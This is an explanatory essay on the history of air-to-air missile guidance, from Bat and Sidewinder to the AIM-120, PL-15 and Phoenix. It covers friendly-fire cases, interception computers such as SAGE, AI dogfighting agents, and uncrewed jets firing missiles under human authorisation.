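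Two cases from 2026 have less complete findings. On the morning of 2 March, during the American war with Iran, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences that were under attack from Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, but does not specify the weapon. Unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* blame at least one Kuwaiti fighter. Binnie's *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (2026) reports that Iranian pilots have since claimed on state television that their raid caused the confusion.

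On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) quotes the command's preliminary explanation, "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". That wording does not show whether the other crew misread good information, received bad information or had no time to check.

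## Fire-and-forget missiles

After launch, a fire-and-forget missile follows the target with its own seeker, without help from the launching aircraft. Unlike a Sparrow crew, the crew can turn away or attack something else while the missile is in flight, but they lose the Sparrow crew's ability to call off the attack.

### Bat and Sidewinder

Bat, the glide bomb that US Navy patrol aircraft used against Japanese ships in 1945, had active radar homing, meaning it carried its own radar transmitter as well as a receiver. Before release, an operator in the aircraft picked out a ship's echo on the bomb's radar picture and locked the radar onto it. The bomb then glided towards that echo by itself, from as far as 20 miles away, and the aircraft could leave. After release, the operator could not correct the bomb if its radar lock slid to another ship or to the shore behind the target.

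Nobody could yet build a missile that homed on an aircraft with its own radar, as Bat did on ships. Radar detection range grows with the fourth root of the target's reflecting area, so if a fighter reflects 10,000 times less than a ship, the same radar detects it at a tenth of the distance. An air-to-air missile also has to be much smaller than Bat, which weighed about 1,600 pounds, so its radar is weaker. The US Navy gave up on an active-radar Sparrow in 1956 because the electronics would not fit.

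The Sidewinder avoided the problem by having no transmitter. A Navy team at China Lake in California designed it in the early 1950s to home on the heat of a jet engine. A spinning mirror in its nose focuses infrared light through a patterned disc onto a heat-sensitive cell. A small hot object produces a flickering signal as the pattern crosses it, while a wide stretch of sky produces a nearly steady one. The timing of the flicker shows the object's direction. The pilot points his fighter at the enemy, hears a growl in his headphones when the cell picks up heat, and fires. From then on the missile steers by proportional navigation, like the Sparrow.

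The Sidewinder was first used in combat over the Taiwan Strait on 24 September 1958. American Marines had secretly fitted the missiles to Taiwanese F-86 Sabres. Chinese MiG-17s could fly higher than the Sabres, and their pilots were used to cruising out of reach of the Sabres' guns. The Taiwanese pilots fired six missiles and reported four MiGs shot down. Conditions were nearly ideal for the missile, because the MiG pilots had no reason to expect one or to dodge it. The Chinese recovered a Sidewinder that had not exploded. Soviet engineers copied it, and North Vietnamese MiG-21s carried the copy a few years later.

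Against pilots who knew about it, the Sidewinder did worse. American crews fired about 450 of them in Southeast Asia, and Higby lists 83 kills there by heat-seeking missiles. The kill probability was therefore roughly 18 per cent, twice the Sparrow's. The early seeker responded mainly to the hot metal inside a tailpipe. Stillion writes that it allowed attacks only from within a 30-degree cone behind the target and from no more than about two nautical miles away. A MiG pilot could turn hard enough to move his tailpipe out of the seeker's view, and the missile might then follow the sun or a bright cloud.

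Cooled detectors can also sense the warm exhaust plume and the aircraft's skin, so pilots no longer had to get behind the target. The AIM-9L, a Sidewinder of the late 1970s, could hit an aircraft flying straight towards it. In Stillion's database of more than 1,450 air-to-air victories claimed since 1965, rear-attack heat-seekers replaced guns, all-direction heat-seekers then replaced rear-attack ones, and long-range missiles account for most victories in recent decades.

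The all-direction Sidewinder also showed how exposed a Sparrow crew was. In mock battles at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada during the 1970s, F-14 and F-15 crews with Sparrows fought small F-5Es armed with the new Sidewinder. The Sparrow crews had to keep flying towards their opponents to illuminate them with radar, and the F-5E pilots often had time to shoot before the Sparrow arrived. When that happened, the umpires scored both aircraft as lost. The American services concluded that they needed a missile with active radar homing that was no bigger than the Sparrow.

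### An AIM-120 shot, step by step

The AIM-120 AMRAAM reached US Air Force squadrons in September 1991, half a year after the Gulf War ended. It is about as long as the Sparrow but weighs 356 pounds instead of 500.

Before launch, the fighter's computer loads the target's position, speed and direction into the missile. These usually come from the fighter's own radar, though another fighter or an AWACS crew can supply them by data link. After the pilot fires, the missile's motor burns for a few seconds, and the missile coasts for the rest of the flight.

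On a long shot, the missile's radar stays off at first. An inertial unit measures the missile's own movements, as in a JDAM, and the missile flies towards the point where it would meet the target if the target held its course. The fighter's radar keeps tracking the target, and the fighter sends updates to the missile by radio. The radar can do this while sweeping across several aircraft, so the fighter can support a missile against each. A sweeping beam also gives a target's warning receiver less evidence of a launch than a beam held on that target would.

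The missile switches on its own radar at a distance the computer worked out, then searches around the target's predicted position. The US Air Force keeps the seeker's range secret, but 15 kilometres against a fighter is plausible. When the seeker finds an echo, it locks on, the missile homes by proportional navigation, and a proximity fuze sets off the 44-pound warhead. If the target tries to jam the radar, the missile can home on the jamming instead.

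The missile therefore guides itself without help only in the last part of a long flight, or throughout a short one. The Royal Air Force at first bought the AIM-120 for its Tornado fighters without the equipment that sends the missile updates in flight. In tests beyond visual range, the AIM-120 did worse than Skyflash, the older British version of the Sparrow, because the new missile's small radar could not make up for the loss of the large one in the fighter.

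### When the updates stop

After firing, a pilot often wants to turn away because the enemy may have fired too. If he turns so far that his radar loses the target, the missile stops receiving updates and continues using the last ones it received.

A target flying at 300 metres per second can be anywhere within 3,000 metres of its last reported position ten seconds after the last update. If it flies straight on, the missile's prediction remains accurate, because its computer assumes a straight path. If the target begins a level 5 g turn at the moment of the last update, it follows a circle with a radius of about 1.9 kilometres. After ten seconds it has turned through 92 degrees and is 2.2 kilometres from the predicted point.

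The seeker can cover only part of this area at a time. The width of a radar beam in degrees is roughly 70 times the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. With a wavelength of three centimetres and an antenna as wide as the AIM-120's seven-inch body, the beam is about 12 degrees wide. At 15 kilometres it covers a circle with a radius of 1.6 kilometres, or nearly 8 square kilometres.

| Time since last update | Farthest the target can be from its last reported position | Distance from the predicted point after a 5 g turn | Beam areas in the whole circle, at 15 km |
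|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1.5 km | 0.6 km | 0.9 |
| 10 seconds | 3 km | 2.2 km | 3.6 |
| 20 seconds | 6 km | 7.2 km | 14.5 |

Five seconds after the last report of the target's position, the missile can almost find the target with a single look. After 20 seconds it has to search an area about fifteen times as large. A target that has reversed course by then is farther from its predicted position than from its last reported one, because the target and the predicted position lie in opposite directions from the last reported position.

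If the missile searches from closer in, the echo is stronger but the beam covers a smaller circle. At 5 kilometres, the 3-kilometre circle has about 33 times the area of the beam's circle. The missile also has less time to correct its course. If it closes at 1,200 metres per second and finds the target 3 kilometres to one side, it needs a steady sideways acceleration of about 4 g from 15 kilometres away and about 35 g from 5 kilometres. A missile that has been coasting for half a minute has probably lost too much speed to turn at 35 g.

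*Game Optimal Support Time of a Medium Range Air-to-Air Missile* (2006) treats a pilot's choice of how long to support his missile as a game between two players, because the best choice depends on what his opponent does. Each extra second of support improves the missile's chance of hitting but brings the pilot closer to the opposing aircraft and any missile it has fired.

### If another aircraft is there

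The missile cannot query an aircraft's identity. It can compare what it detects with the target's expected position and closing speed, which excludes aircraft flying the other way or far outside the predicted area. But a friendly fighter chasing the target may be a kilometre behind it at the same speed. If the target turns while the friendly fighter flies straight on, the friendly fighter will match the prediction better than the target does.

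The updates guard against this early in the flight by keeping the search area small and centred on the aircraft that the pilot chose. That protection ends if the pilot turns away and breaks his radar lock. Unlike a Sparrow, an AIM-120 then still flies to the predicted point, switches on its radar and homes on what it finds there. The AIM-120D, in service since the 2010s, has a two-way link that in principle lets a crew redirect the missile, but this does not help a crew that has turned away or has not noticed the mistake.

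A pilot can also launch an AIM-120 without a radar track. The seeker then turns on immediately and the missile follows the first object it detects, so the missile selects the target after the pilot decides to attack. This may suit a pilot who is alone among several enemies, but if friendly or neutral aircraft are nearby, the missile could follow one of them instead.

Some missiles have gone astray. In August 2018 a Spanish Eurofighter pilot launched one by accident over Estonia, and a ten-day search failed to find it. In September 2025 a Polish F-16 pilot fired an AIM-120, which costs about a million dollars, at a Russian attack drone. It missed the drone and tore the roof off a house in the village of Wyryki-Wola.

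Proving that a missile was at fault for hitting the wrong aircraft is harder, because the crew may have picked the wrong target. The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 looks like an error made before launch. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relays a report, based on three unnamed people, that a single Kuwaiti fighter fired three missiles and brought down all three jets while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. One missile may stray to a nearby aircraft, but three hits from three shots suggest that the missiles hit the aircraft the pilot had targeted.

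It is not yet known why an F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz in December 2026. D'Urso (2026), in *“Incorrect Targeting” Brought Down the F-16 in the Strait of Hormuz*, cites reports that the F-16 was one of a pair and that another American fighter fired. The American command has said that the loss followed several Iranian drone and missile launches, so a missile fired at a drone may have homed in on the F-16 instead. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that it was unclear whether anything had struck the jet.

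### Phoenix and its six targets

The AIM-54 Phoenix combined mid-course guidance with active homing almost twenty years before the AIM-120. It weighed about 1,000 pounds, flew at up to five times the speed of sound and had a range of about 100 miles. Only the Navy's F-14 could carry it, and the Navy wanted it to stop Soviet bombers before they could launch missiles at a carrier.

The F-14's radar could track 24 aircraft at once as it swept the sky, and the fighter could guide six missiles to six different targets. For most of its flight, each missile steered by the fighter's radar signals reflected from its target, which it picked up briefly each time the beam swept past. Near the end, it switched on its own radar. The fighter's computer ranked the targets by threat and proposed a firing order, which the crewman in the back seat could overrule, so a machine now did part of the choosing. In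 a test off California in November 1973, one crew fired six missiles at six drones in 38 seconds, and four hit.

American crews hardly used the Phoenix in war. In 1991 the F-14 could not meet the coalition's identification rules by itself, so the missile's range was of little use. Higby records the first known American combat shots on 5 January 1999, when two missiles were fired and both missed. Another missed a MiG-23 that September, and the Navy retired the Phoenix in 2004 without a confirmed kill.

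Iran, which had bought F-14s and Phoenixes before its 1979 revolution, may have had far more success. Tom Cooper and Farzad Bishop, in *Iranian F-14 Tomcat Units in Combat* (2004), credit Iranian crews with more than 60 Phoenix kills in the war with Iraq. The most striking claim is that a single missile destroyed three MiG-23s in close formation in January 1981. This is physically possible because the Phoenix had a large warhead and a tight formation can appear on radar as one echo. But Iraq never published loss records that could confirm the crews' accounts, and Western analysts of the time believed that Iran used its F-14s mostly as flying radar posts.

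The Phoenix probably shot down some Iraqi aircraft, perhaps many, but the claims are not reliable enough to calculate a kill probability. If even a third of the claims are right, Iranian crews had shot down more aircraft with active radar missiles by 1988 than American crews did with the AIM-120 in the following two decades.

### The AIM-120 in combat

An American F-16 pilot scored the AIM-120's first kill on 27 December 1992, against an Iraqi MiG-25 in the southern no-fly zone. Ground crew had sent the missile back as defective the day before. Another F-16 pilot shot down a MiG-23 three weeks later. Higby notes that the published records of these fights don't include the number of missiles fired or the range. He also doubts that the AIM-120 kill over Bosnia in 1994 came from beyond visual range, because the same pair of F-16s was attacking the same formation with Sidewinders.

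The best-known setback came on 5 January 1999, when two Iraqi MiG-25s entered the southern no-fly zone and pointed their radars at two F-15Cs. The F-15 pilots fired four missiles, all of which missed. Two F-14 crews then fired the two Phoenixes, and the MiGs escaped those too. Higby sees this as a return to the record of the Vietnam War. That conclusion is too strong for one encounter. All six missiles were fired at the same two aircraft, so the shots were not separate tests, and the MiG-25 is among the fastest fighters ever built. Its pilot can make most missiles run out of speed by turning for home early. According to some later accounts, the motors of both Phoenixes also failed to light. The encounter does show that active homing does not help when a missile cannot catch its target.

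In a 2008 briefing for the RAND Corporation, John Stillion and Scott Perdue counted ten kills from 17 AIM-120s, a kill probability of 59 per cent. Six of the kills came from 13 missiles fired beyond visual range, a rate of 46 per cent. The other four missiles, fired at shorter range, all killed their targets. These percentages are uncertain because so few missiles were fired. A missile with a true kill rate anywhere between about one-third and four-fifths could plausibly have produced ten kills in 17 shots.

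Most of the aircraft shot down with the AIM-120 were easy targets. Several of the Yugoslav MiG-29s in 1999 had radars or warning receivers that did not work, and one of the missile's ten kills was an American Black Hawk helicopter, whose crew had no reason to expect an attack. The AIM-120's overall hit rate is almost the same as the 60 per cent that Watts prefers for the F-15C's Sparrows in 1991, so there is no evidence here that it hits more often than the last Sparrows did. Its advantage is that the pilot can leave sooner and shoot at several aircraft at once.

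Later kills do not make the success rate any clearer, because air forces seldom announce their misses. Turkish F-16 pilots shot down a Syrian MiG-23 in 2014, a Russian Su-24 in 2015 and several Syrian aircraft in March 2020. One of these, an L-39 trainer, was reportedly hit from 45 kilometres away, then the longest AIM-120 kill on record. In June 2017 a US Navy pilot, Michael Tremel, fired a modern Sidewinder at a Syrian Su-22 and missed, then shot it down with an AIM-120. Some reports attributed the miss to flares, but Tremel said that he had lost sight of the smoke trail and did not know what had happened to the missile.

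### Long shots over Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its Su-35 pilots carried the R-77-1, an active missile that homes with its own radar, while Ukrainian pilots had the semi-active R-27, which needs the fighter's radar until impact. Justin Bronk, Nick Reynolds and Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, interviewed Ukrainian airmen for a study published that November. They found that Russian pilots could fire from far outside the R-27's range and turn away, while Ukrainian pilots had to keep flying towards the incoming missile to fire back. The Ukrainians mostly survived by flying low, where the ground hid them from radar.

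Russian MiG-31 crews also fired the R-37M, a heavy missile with a claimed range of more than 300 kilometres. The same study reported up to six shots a day in October 2022, and described the missile as hard to evade and disruptive to Ukrainian missions even when it missed. Russian sources have claimed kills at well over 150 kilometres, but nobody outside Russia has been able to check those distances. Some Ukrainian losses to these missiles are certain, but no one has published the shot totals needed to calculate a kill probability.

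In July 2026 a Ukrainian F-16 shot down a Russian fighter, the first known time an F-16 had done so. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported the shootdown to a Senate committee. Satam (2026), in *Ukrainian F-16 Shot Down Russian Fighter for the First Time*, links his testimony to a Ukrainian claim on 8 July to have shot down a Su-35S. A Russian Telegram channel with ties to front-line squadrons appeared to confirm that loss, and footage from a Ukrainian drone shows the wreck. Satam says Caine did not name the type of Russian fighter, but Chiu (2026), in *Ukrainian F-16 Shoots Down Russian Su-35 in First Air-to-Air Kill*, says he did.

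The loss of the Su-35S is therefore about as well established as any in this war, but how it happened is less certain. Chiu describes a trap in which a Ukrainian MiG-29 lured the Russian pilot out so that two F-16s could attack. The Telegram channel mentions several Ukrainian aircraft and a Patriot battery. Neither account establishes which missile hit or from how far away, so the fight cannot yet be used as evidence about long-range shooting.

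### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The AIM-120 had been used in one earlier fight between Indian and Pakistani pilots. On 27 February 2019 a Pakistani pilot shot down an Indian MiG-21, and Pakistan captured its pilot. Indian officials displayed pieces of an AIM-120 as proof that Pakistan had used its American F-16s. India says it shot down an F-16 in return, which Pakistan denies.

The fighting on the night of 6 to 7 May 2025 was much larger. India struck targets in Pakistan after an attack on tourists in Kashmir, and more than a hundred aircraft fought for about an hour. Both sides largely stayed in their own airspace and fired across the border. Pakistan's Chinese-built J-10C fighters carried the PL-15, an active radar missile with a longer range than most AIM-120s.

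| Claim | Response from the other side | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan: six Indian aircraft, including three Rafales | India admitted losing aircraft but gave no number and denied that it was six | Wreckage of a Rafale; France's air force chief spoke of evidence for three losses, a Rafale, a Sukhoi and a Mirage 2000 |
| India: five Pakistani fighters and one larger aircraft, credited to ground-based missiles | Pakistan denied losing any | No public wreckage that settles the claim |

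American officials told Reuters within two days that J-10s had shot down at least two Indian aircraft, one of them a Rafale. Given their account and the wreckage, it is almost certain that a J-10 shot down one Rafale, and likely that India lost two or three aircraft. Pakistan's full claim and all of India's claims remain unconfirmed.

The range is less certain than the losses. Reuters reported in August 2025 that, according to Pakistani officials, the missile was fired at the Rafale from about 200 kilometres away, and that Indian pilots had believed they were safe because their intelligence put the exported PL-15's range at about 150 kilometres. Both governments had reasons to like this account, since it made Pakistan's weapons look good and let India blame bad intelligence instead of its pilots or aircraft. Villagers in Indian Punjab also found a PL-15 almost intact in a field, so at least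 one long-range shot missed.

If the missile averaged 1,000 metres per second and the Rafale approached at 250, a 200-kilometre shot took 160 seconds. In that time the Rafale could have moved 40 kilometres, far more than a seeker could search, so the missile must have received updates for most of its flight. Pakistani officials told Reuters that the J-10 pilots kept their own radars off and used data from a surveillance aircraft farther back. If so, the pilot who fired could turn away at once, because the surveillance aircraft's crew or equipment had taken over following the target.

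Missiles with even longer ranges are coming. In August 2026 the US Navy revealed the AIM-424 Malice, which it calls simply a long-range air-to-air missile (Sakurai, 2026, *U.S. Navy Reveals AIM-424 “Malice” Long-Range Air-to-Air Missile*). The farther such a missile flies, the longer the pilot who fired it, or someone else, has to keep tracking the target.

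## Flying the interception and timing the launch

Before an air-to-air missile can follow a target, the pilot has to steer the fighter to a position from which the missile can reach the target, then fire at the right moment. This work is mostly aiming, and the US Air Force began handing it to computers in the 1950s, long before its missiles were reliable.

### Interceptors steered from the ground

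The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), a network of computer centres for the air defence of North America, began operating in 1958. Radar stations sent their readings by telephone line to more than twenty centres, most of which had a pair of IBM computers with nearly 50,000 vacuum tubes each. The computer joined successive echoes into tracks and showed them on screens. Operators compared the tracks with airliners' flight plans, decided which aircraft were suspicious and assigned an interceptor to each. The computer then calculated the course, speed and height each interceptor needed to reach its target, and corrected them as new echoes arrived.

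A radio data link carried these commands to the fighter. In the F-106, which entered service in 1959, they could go straight to the autopilot. The pilot took off, then watched his instruments while the ground computer steered. Near the end of the interception, he searched for the bomber on his own radar and locked on, and afterwards he flew home and landed.

SAGE also steered Bomarc, a winged anti-aircraft missile with a range of more than 200 miles. For most of the flight, the computer did much the same work for Bomarc as for a piloted interceptor. Unlike the missile, a pilot could inspect a suspicious aircraft and leave it alone if it turned out to be an airliner off its route.

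### Rockets that the computer released

The last seconds of an interception were automatic too. A fighter chasing a jet bomber from behind closed slowly and flew into the fire of its tail guns, so interceptors of the 1950s approached from the side and fired unguided rockets across the bomber's path. At 250 metres per second, a bomber 30 metres long passes a point in about an eighth of a second, too short a time for any pilot to time the shot reliably. The pilot kept a steering dot centred on his display and held down the trigger, and the fire-control computer released the rockets when it calculated that they would meet the bomber.

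The Genie, in service from 1957, was an unguided rocket with a nuclear warhead of about 1.5 kilotons. The fire-control system tracked the target and computed the moment of release. The pilot armed the weapon, used the trigger to consent to its release, and turned away hard to escape the explosion. A time fuze set off the warhead. In 1956 President Eisenhower had approved advance authority for air-defence commanders to use nuclear weapons against attacking bombers. No crew fired a Genie in combat, and the only test of a live warhead took place over Nevada in July 1957.

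All of these calculations assumed that the target would fly straight. Suppose a Genie takes five seconds to arrive. A bomber that banks 30 degrees as the rocket leaves will be about 70 metres from the predicted point, well inside the warhead's lethal radius of roughly 300 metres, but a fighter that begins a 5 g turn will be nearly 600 metres away.

Steering from the ground had the same weakness. A long-range radar of the period took about 12 seconds to sweep the whole sky, and in that time a fighter in a 5 g turn at 250 metres per second changes direction by about 130 degrees. A course computed from the last two echoes would send the interceptor to the wrong place. Stillion explains that the designers also assumed controllers would know the positions of all friendly and enemy aircraft well enough for crews to fire from ten miles or more. Over North Vietnam, controllers often lacked this information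 because fighters mingled at low altitude, beyond the reach of many radars.

With ordinary rockets, even a slow target could defeat the system if it kept turning. On 16 August 1956 the US Navy lost control of a target drone, a propeller-driven Hellcat fighter from the Second World War, which flew over southern California. The crews of two Air Force F-89D interceptors sent after it first tried automatic release, but a design fault kept the rockets from firing while the drone turned. They then fired by hand, without optical sights, which the Air Force had removed because the automatic system seemed to make them unnecessary. They fired all 208 of their rockets, and all missed. The drone ran out of fuel and crashed in the desert, and the rockets started brush fires.

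### The launch zone

Before launching a guided missile, the pilot needs to know whether it will have enough speed and time to reach the target, which depends on what the target does next. The moment of release no longer has to be exact to a fraction of a second.

A missile might cover 36 kilometres in 40 seconds before it becomes too slow to turn. A target flying towards it at 300 metres per second covers 12 kilometres in that time, so the missile can reach it from 48 kilometres away. If the target is flying away at the same speed, the missile has to make up those 12 kilometres, so the pilot must fire from within 24 kilometres. If the target turns round at the moment of launch, the maximum range is slightly more than 24 kilometres, because the turn takes a few seconds. Range also increases with height. At 40,000 feet the air is about a quarter as dense as at sea level, so a coasting missile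 keeps its speed for much longer.

Engineers simulate thousands of missile flights beforehand and reduce the results to formulas, because nobody can work out the launch range in the cockpit. The fighter's computer feeds the height, speed and direction of both aircraft into these formulas several times a second. The pilot's display has a vertical scale with a pointer for the target's current distance. One mark shows the maximum range at which the missile will hit if the target holds its course. A second, closer mark shows the range from which the target can't escape even by turning and flying away, and a third shows the minimum range. In the F/A-18, the word SHOOT also appears when the conditions are right.

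F-4 crews in Vietnam had only a simpler version of this calculation, which was of little use in hard-turning fights. Solid-state electronics later made better envelope calculations possible, and Stillion lists these among the reasons missiles did much better in 1991.

The computer in a modern fighter does a harder calculation than the one in an F-106 but normally leaves the timing of the shot to the pilot. This returns to the pilot a decision that had been delegated to the computer, with good reason. An unguided rocket had one right moment for release, and the computer could find it. With a modern missile, the two outer marks on the scale may be 20 kilometres apart, and a shot taken between them could succeed or fail. An early shot may force the enemy to turn away, while a late one is more likely to hit but brings the pilot closer to the enemy's missiles. The choice depends on how many missiles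 the pilot has left and what he is trying to protect, which the formulas leave out.

### Controllers who do the searching

The job of searching for enemy aircraft passed mainly from pilots to other people, the airborne controllers. In the 1991 Gulf War, controllers identified enemy aircraft at an average distance of 70 nautical miles, fighters' own radar detected them at 42, and pilots fired at ten. At a closing speed of 1,000 knots, a pilot would have heard about the enemy roughly 100 seconds before his radar showed it, and then had nearly two minutes before he fired. Stillion estimates that the controllers in effect extended the fighters' sensor range by about 65 per cent.

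Even a late warning could decide a fight. On the first day of that war, Lieutenant Commander Mark Fox was one of four F/A-18 pilots flying to bomb an airfield when the crew of an E-2C, the Navy's carrier-based radar aircraft, warned them of two MiG-21s 15 miles ahead. The two groups were closing at 1,200 knots and would meet in 45 seconds. Within 20 seconds, Fox and another pilot had each shot down a MiG. The MiGs were flying faster than sound, which in an earlier war would have helped them surprise their opponents.

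The controllers reduced the need for skilful flying. By Stillion's count, pilots had to manoeuvre hard to reach a firing position in only four of the 33 engagements with fixed-wing aircraft, though the percentages printed beside that count are closer to five of 33. No American aircraft flew faster than 650 knots, even against targets flying at 700 or more.

A controller on the radio can describe only one or two groups of aircraft at a time, and the pilot has to turn the words into a mental picture. A data link such as Link 16, which NATO air forces use, puts the tracks from other aircraft and radars directly on his display. Stillion cites a 2005 RAND study of mock air combat in which pilots with voice and data links had more than twice the kill ratio of pilots with voice alone. A controller who speaks to a pilot has looked at the contact and chosen what to mention, whereas computers combine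 and pass on most of the tracks on a linked display. The pilot may see much more, but he also receives any mistake in a track whose origin he doesn't know.

### Pilots as managers

Steven Fino, who flew F-15Cs and wrote the study of the F-4's missiles, describes pilots' reactions to such equipment in a later book, *Tiger Check* (2017). They knew it made them deadlier, but they feared it would take away the experience that had drawn them to flying fighters, that of winning by eyesight, nerve and skill with the controls.

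Later pilots put it more neutrally, calling themselves "battle managers" more than joystick handlers, according to the strategist Peter Singer in Scientific American's *Future “Top Guns” Will Be Battle Managers Flying Bigger, Slower Aircraft*. Ray O'Mara, a former F-15 pilot, expects a "radical change" in what it means to be a fighter pilot. The old way of fighting had injured him. He lost two discs in his neck after years of hard turns, and surgeons fused three of his vertebrae.

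Managing the systems takes skill too. An F-15 pilot has to choose where to point the radar, notice when a track is wrong and assign targets within the formation. Hwang's double kill in 1999 depended on these skills. Pilots had less to do by hand, but more to judge as the information in the cockpit increased.

Forecasts that fighters would soon fly without pilots have been less reliable. In 2015 Ray Mabus, the Secretary of the Navy, predicted that the F-35 would be the last crewed strike fighter his department bought. General Mark Welsh, the Air Force's chief of staff, disagreed, and in March 2025 the Air Force ordered another crewed fighter, the F-47.

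### Software in a dogfight

SAGE steered an interceptor towards a predicted point. Software that fights a manoeuvring opponent has to respond to his movements from moment to moment. From 2019, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded attempts to build such software with machine learning.

In DARPA's AlphaDogfight trials of August 2020, programs from eight teams fought each other in a simulator. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none, also in simulation. The conditions favoured the program. It received the opponent's exact position and speed at all times, which no sensor provides. The only weapon was a simulated gun that scored whenever the opponent was within 3,000 feet and almost exactly ahead. The program won largely with head-on gun attacks, which American pilots are not allowed to practise because of the risk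 of collision. The program controlled the gun, and nobody authorised individual shots.

The live trials used the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it, with two pilots on board who could take over. Between December 2022 and September 2023 it made 21 flights for the programme, ending in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at a combined 1,200 miles per hour. The weapons were simulated, and DARPA did not announce who had won. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that in May 2024 the Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in an F-16 under software control as it chased a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour. Kendall said afterwards that he would trust such software to decide whether to launch weapons. His flight was poor evidence for that, because it tested whether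 the software could fly, and software that flies well may still follow the wrong aircraft.

DARPA had picked the dogfight, although it had become the rarest kind of air combat and long-range combat mattered more in actual wars. Its managers saw it as a way to win pilots' trust, because every fighter pilot learns to dogfight and can judge whether the software does it well.

### Agents at long range

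The first well-documented trial of a software agent, a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, in long-range fighter combat began in Sweden on 28 May 2025. The agent was Centaur, made by the German company Helsing. It controlled the manoeuvres of a Gripen E through engagements beyond visual range and told the pilot when to fire. The first opponents were simulated, but on the third flight, on 3 June, the opponent was a real Gripen D. The pilot kept the decision to shoot, and the aircraft fired no missiles. In effect, Centaur combined the steering that SAGE had once done from the ground with the SHOOT cue of an F/A-18, and could also react to an opponent trying to win.

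Saab, which builds the Gripen, has its own agents, and one of them also controlled a Gripen E in beyond-visual-range trials (Singsit, 2026, *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*). The company had been flying such agents for about two years before it described them to journalists in October 2026, according to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026). Their tasks include assessing an area, keeping an enemy out of it and judging the damage after an attack. Peter Nilsson, who runs Saab's advanced programmes, said that they were ready for operational use and that the Swedish customer needed "months, or single digits of years" to absorb them.

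Saab trains some of these agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program fights the same simulated battle repeatedly and adjusts itself to do more of whatever earned a high score. AIN reports that the company's new computing centre in Linköping can simulate a one-hour flight a billion times in the period its older computers needed for 1,200 runs. More repetition makes an agent better at the simulated battle, but it can't correct errors in how the simulation represents the enemy's missiles or tactics. Simpler tests had misled the Sparrow's makers in the same way before Vietnam.

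American tests have moved towards giving the software less perfect information. According to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026), agents flew the X-62A through 27 interceptions over eight flights, using an infrared sensor pod. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the target was a real T-38 training jet. An infrared sensor measures a target's direction well but does not directly measure its distance, so this was a much harder problem than the one Heron's program had faced in 2020. The software's job was to bring the aircraft into position, as SAGE had done, and there was no live shot to authorise. The Air Force has also begun flying several more F-16s that software can control, with pilots on board during the tests, according to *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026).

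### Uncrewed fighters that fire missiles

Between November 2025 and November 2026, four types of uncrewed jet fired radar-guided air-to-air missiles in tests.

| Aircraft | Date | Target | Who authorised the shot | What the aircraft's own systems did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kızılelma (Turkey) | 29 November 2025 | A real jet-powered drone, which the missile hit | Presumably the crew in its ground station | Tracked the target by radar and launched the missile |
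| MQ-28 Ghost Bat (Australia) | December 2025 | A real jet-powered drone, which the missile destroyed | An operator in an E-7A radar aircraft | Moved into position and launched the missile |
| YFQ-44A (United States) | July 2026 | Simulated | A human operator | Carried out the firing sequence |
| YFQ-42A (United States) | November 2026 | Simulated | A human operator, whose command the aircraft carried out | Launched the missile from an internal bay |

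*Turkey's Kızılelma combat drone hits test target in all-Turkish setup* (Yaylali, 2025) reports that the Turkish shot was the first in which Kızılelma hit an aerial target beyond visual range. The aircraft's own radar supplied the data for the shot, so Kızılelma came closest of the four to doing a fighter's whole job.

The Australian test divided the work among more people. The crew of an F/A-18F found and tracked the target, and their data went to the MQ-28 and to the E-7A, a radar aircraft like the AWACS. The MQ-28's software flew it to a firing position, an operator in the E-7A gave permission, and the MQ-28 fired.

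The two American aircraft belong to a programme called Collaborative Combat Aircraft. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the YFQ-44A's missile was inert and its target digital, existing only as data. D'Urso describes the YFQ-42A's missile as live, but its target was also digital. Because neither target was physical, the tests could show that the command reached the aircraft and that the missile separated cleanly, but not whether the aircraft would have found an enemy or the missile would have hit one.

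According to Air Data News, the U.S. Air Force said the YFQ-44A went through the firing sequence after an operator had authorised it. Before the shot, the service had checked in simulation that the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely, according to its *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. It used similar words about the YFQ-42A, quoted by Rogoway (2026) in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*. In a summary of the July test, the Air Force stresses "the retention of human oversight for weapon release". "Oversight" is a looser word than "authorisation", since it would also cover an operator who watches and can object.

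How closely a person can oversee these aircraft will depend on how many he or she commands. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed an FQ-44, the production form of the YFQ-44A, from his cockpit. He gave general instructions and left the flying to the aircraft, so Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, compares him to a quarterback. A pilot with one such aircraft can probably study each shot before approving it. A pilot who leads several, while flying his own fighter and watching for missiles, may have only a few seconds for each shot. Rogoway reports that the Air Force wants at least 500 of the first generation by 2032.

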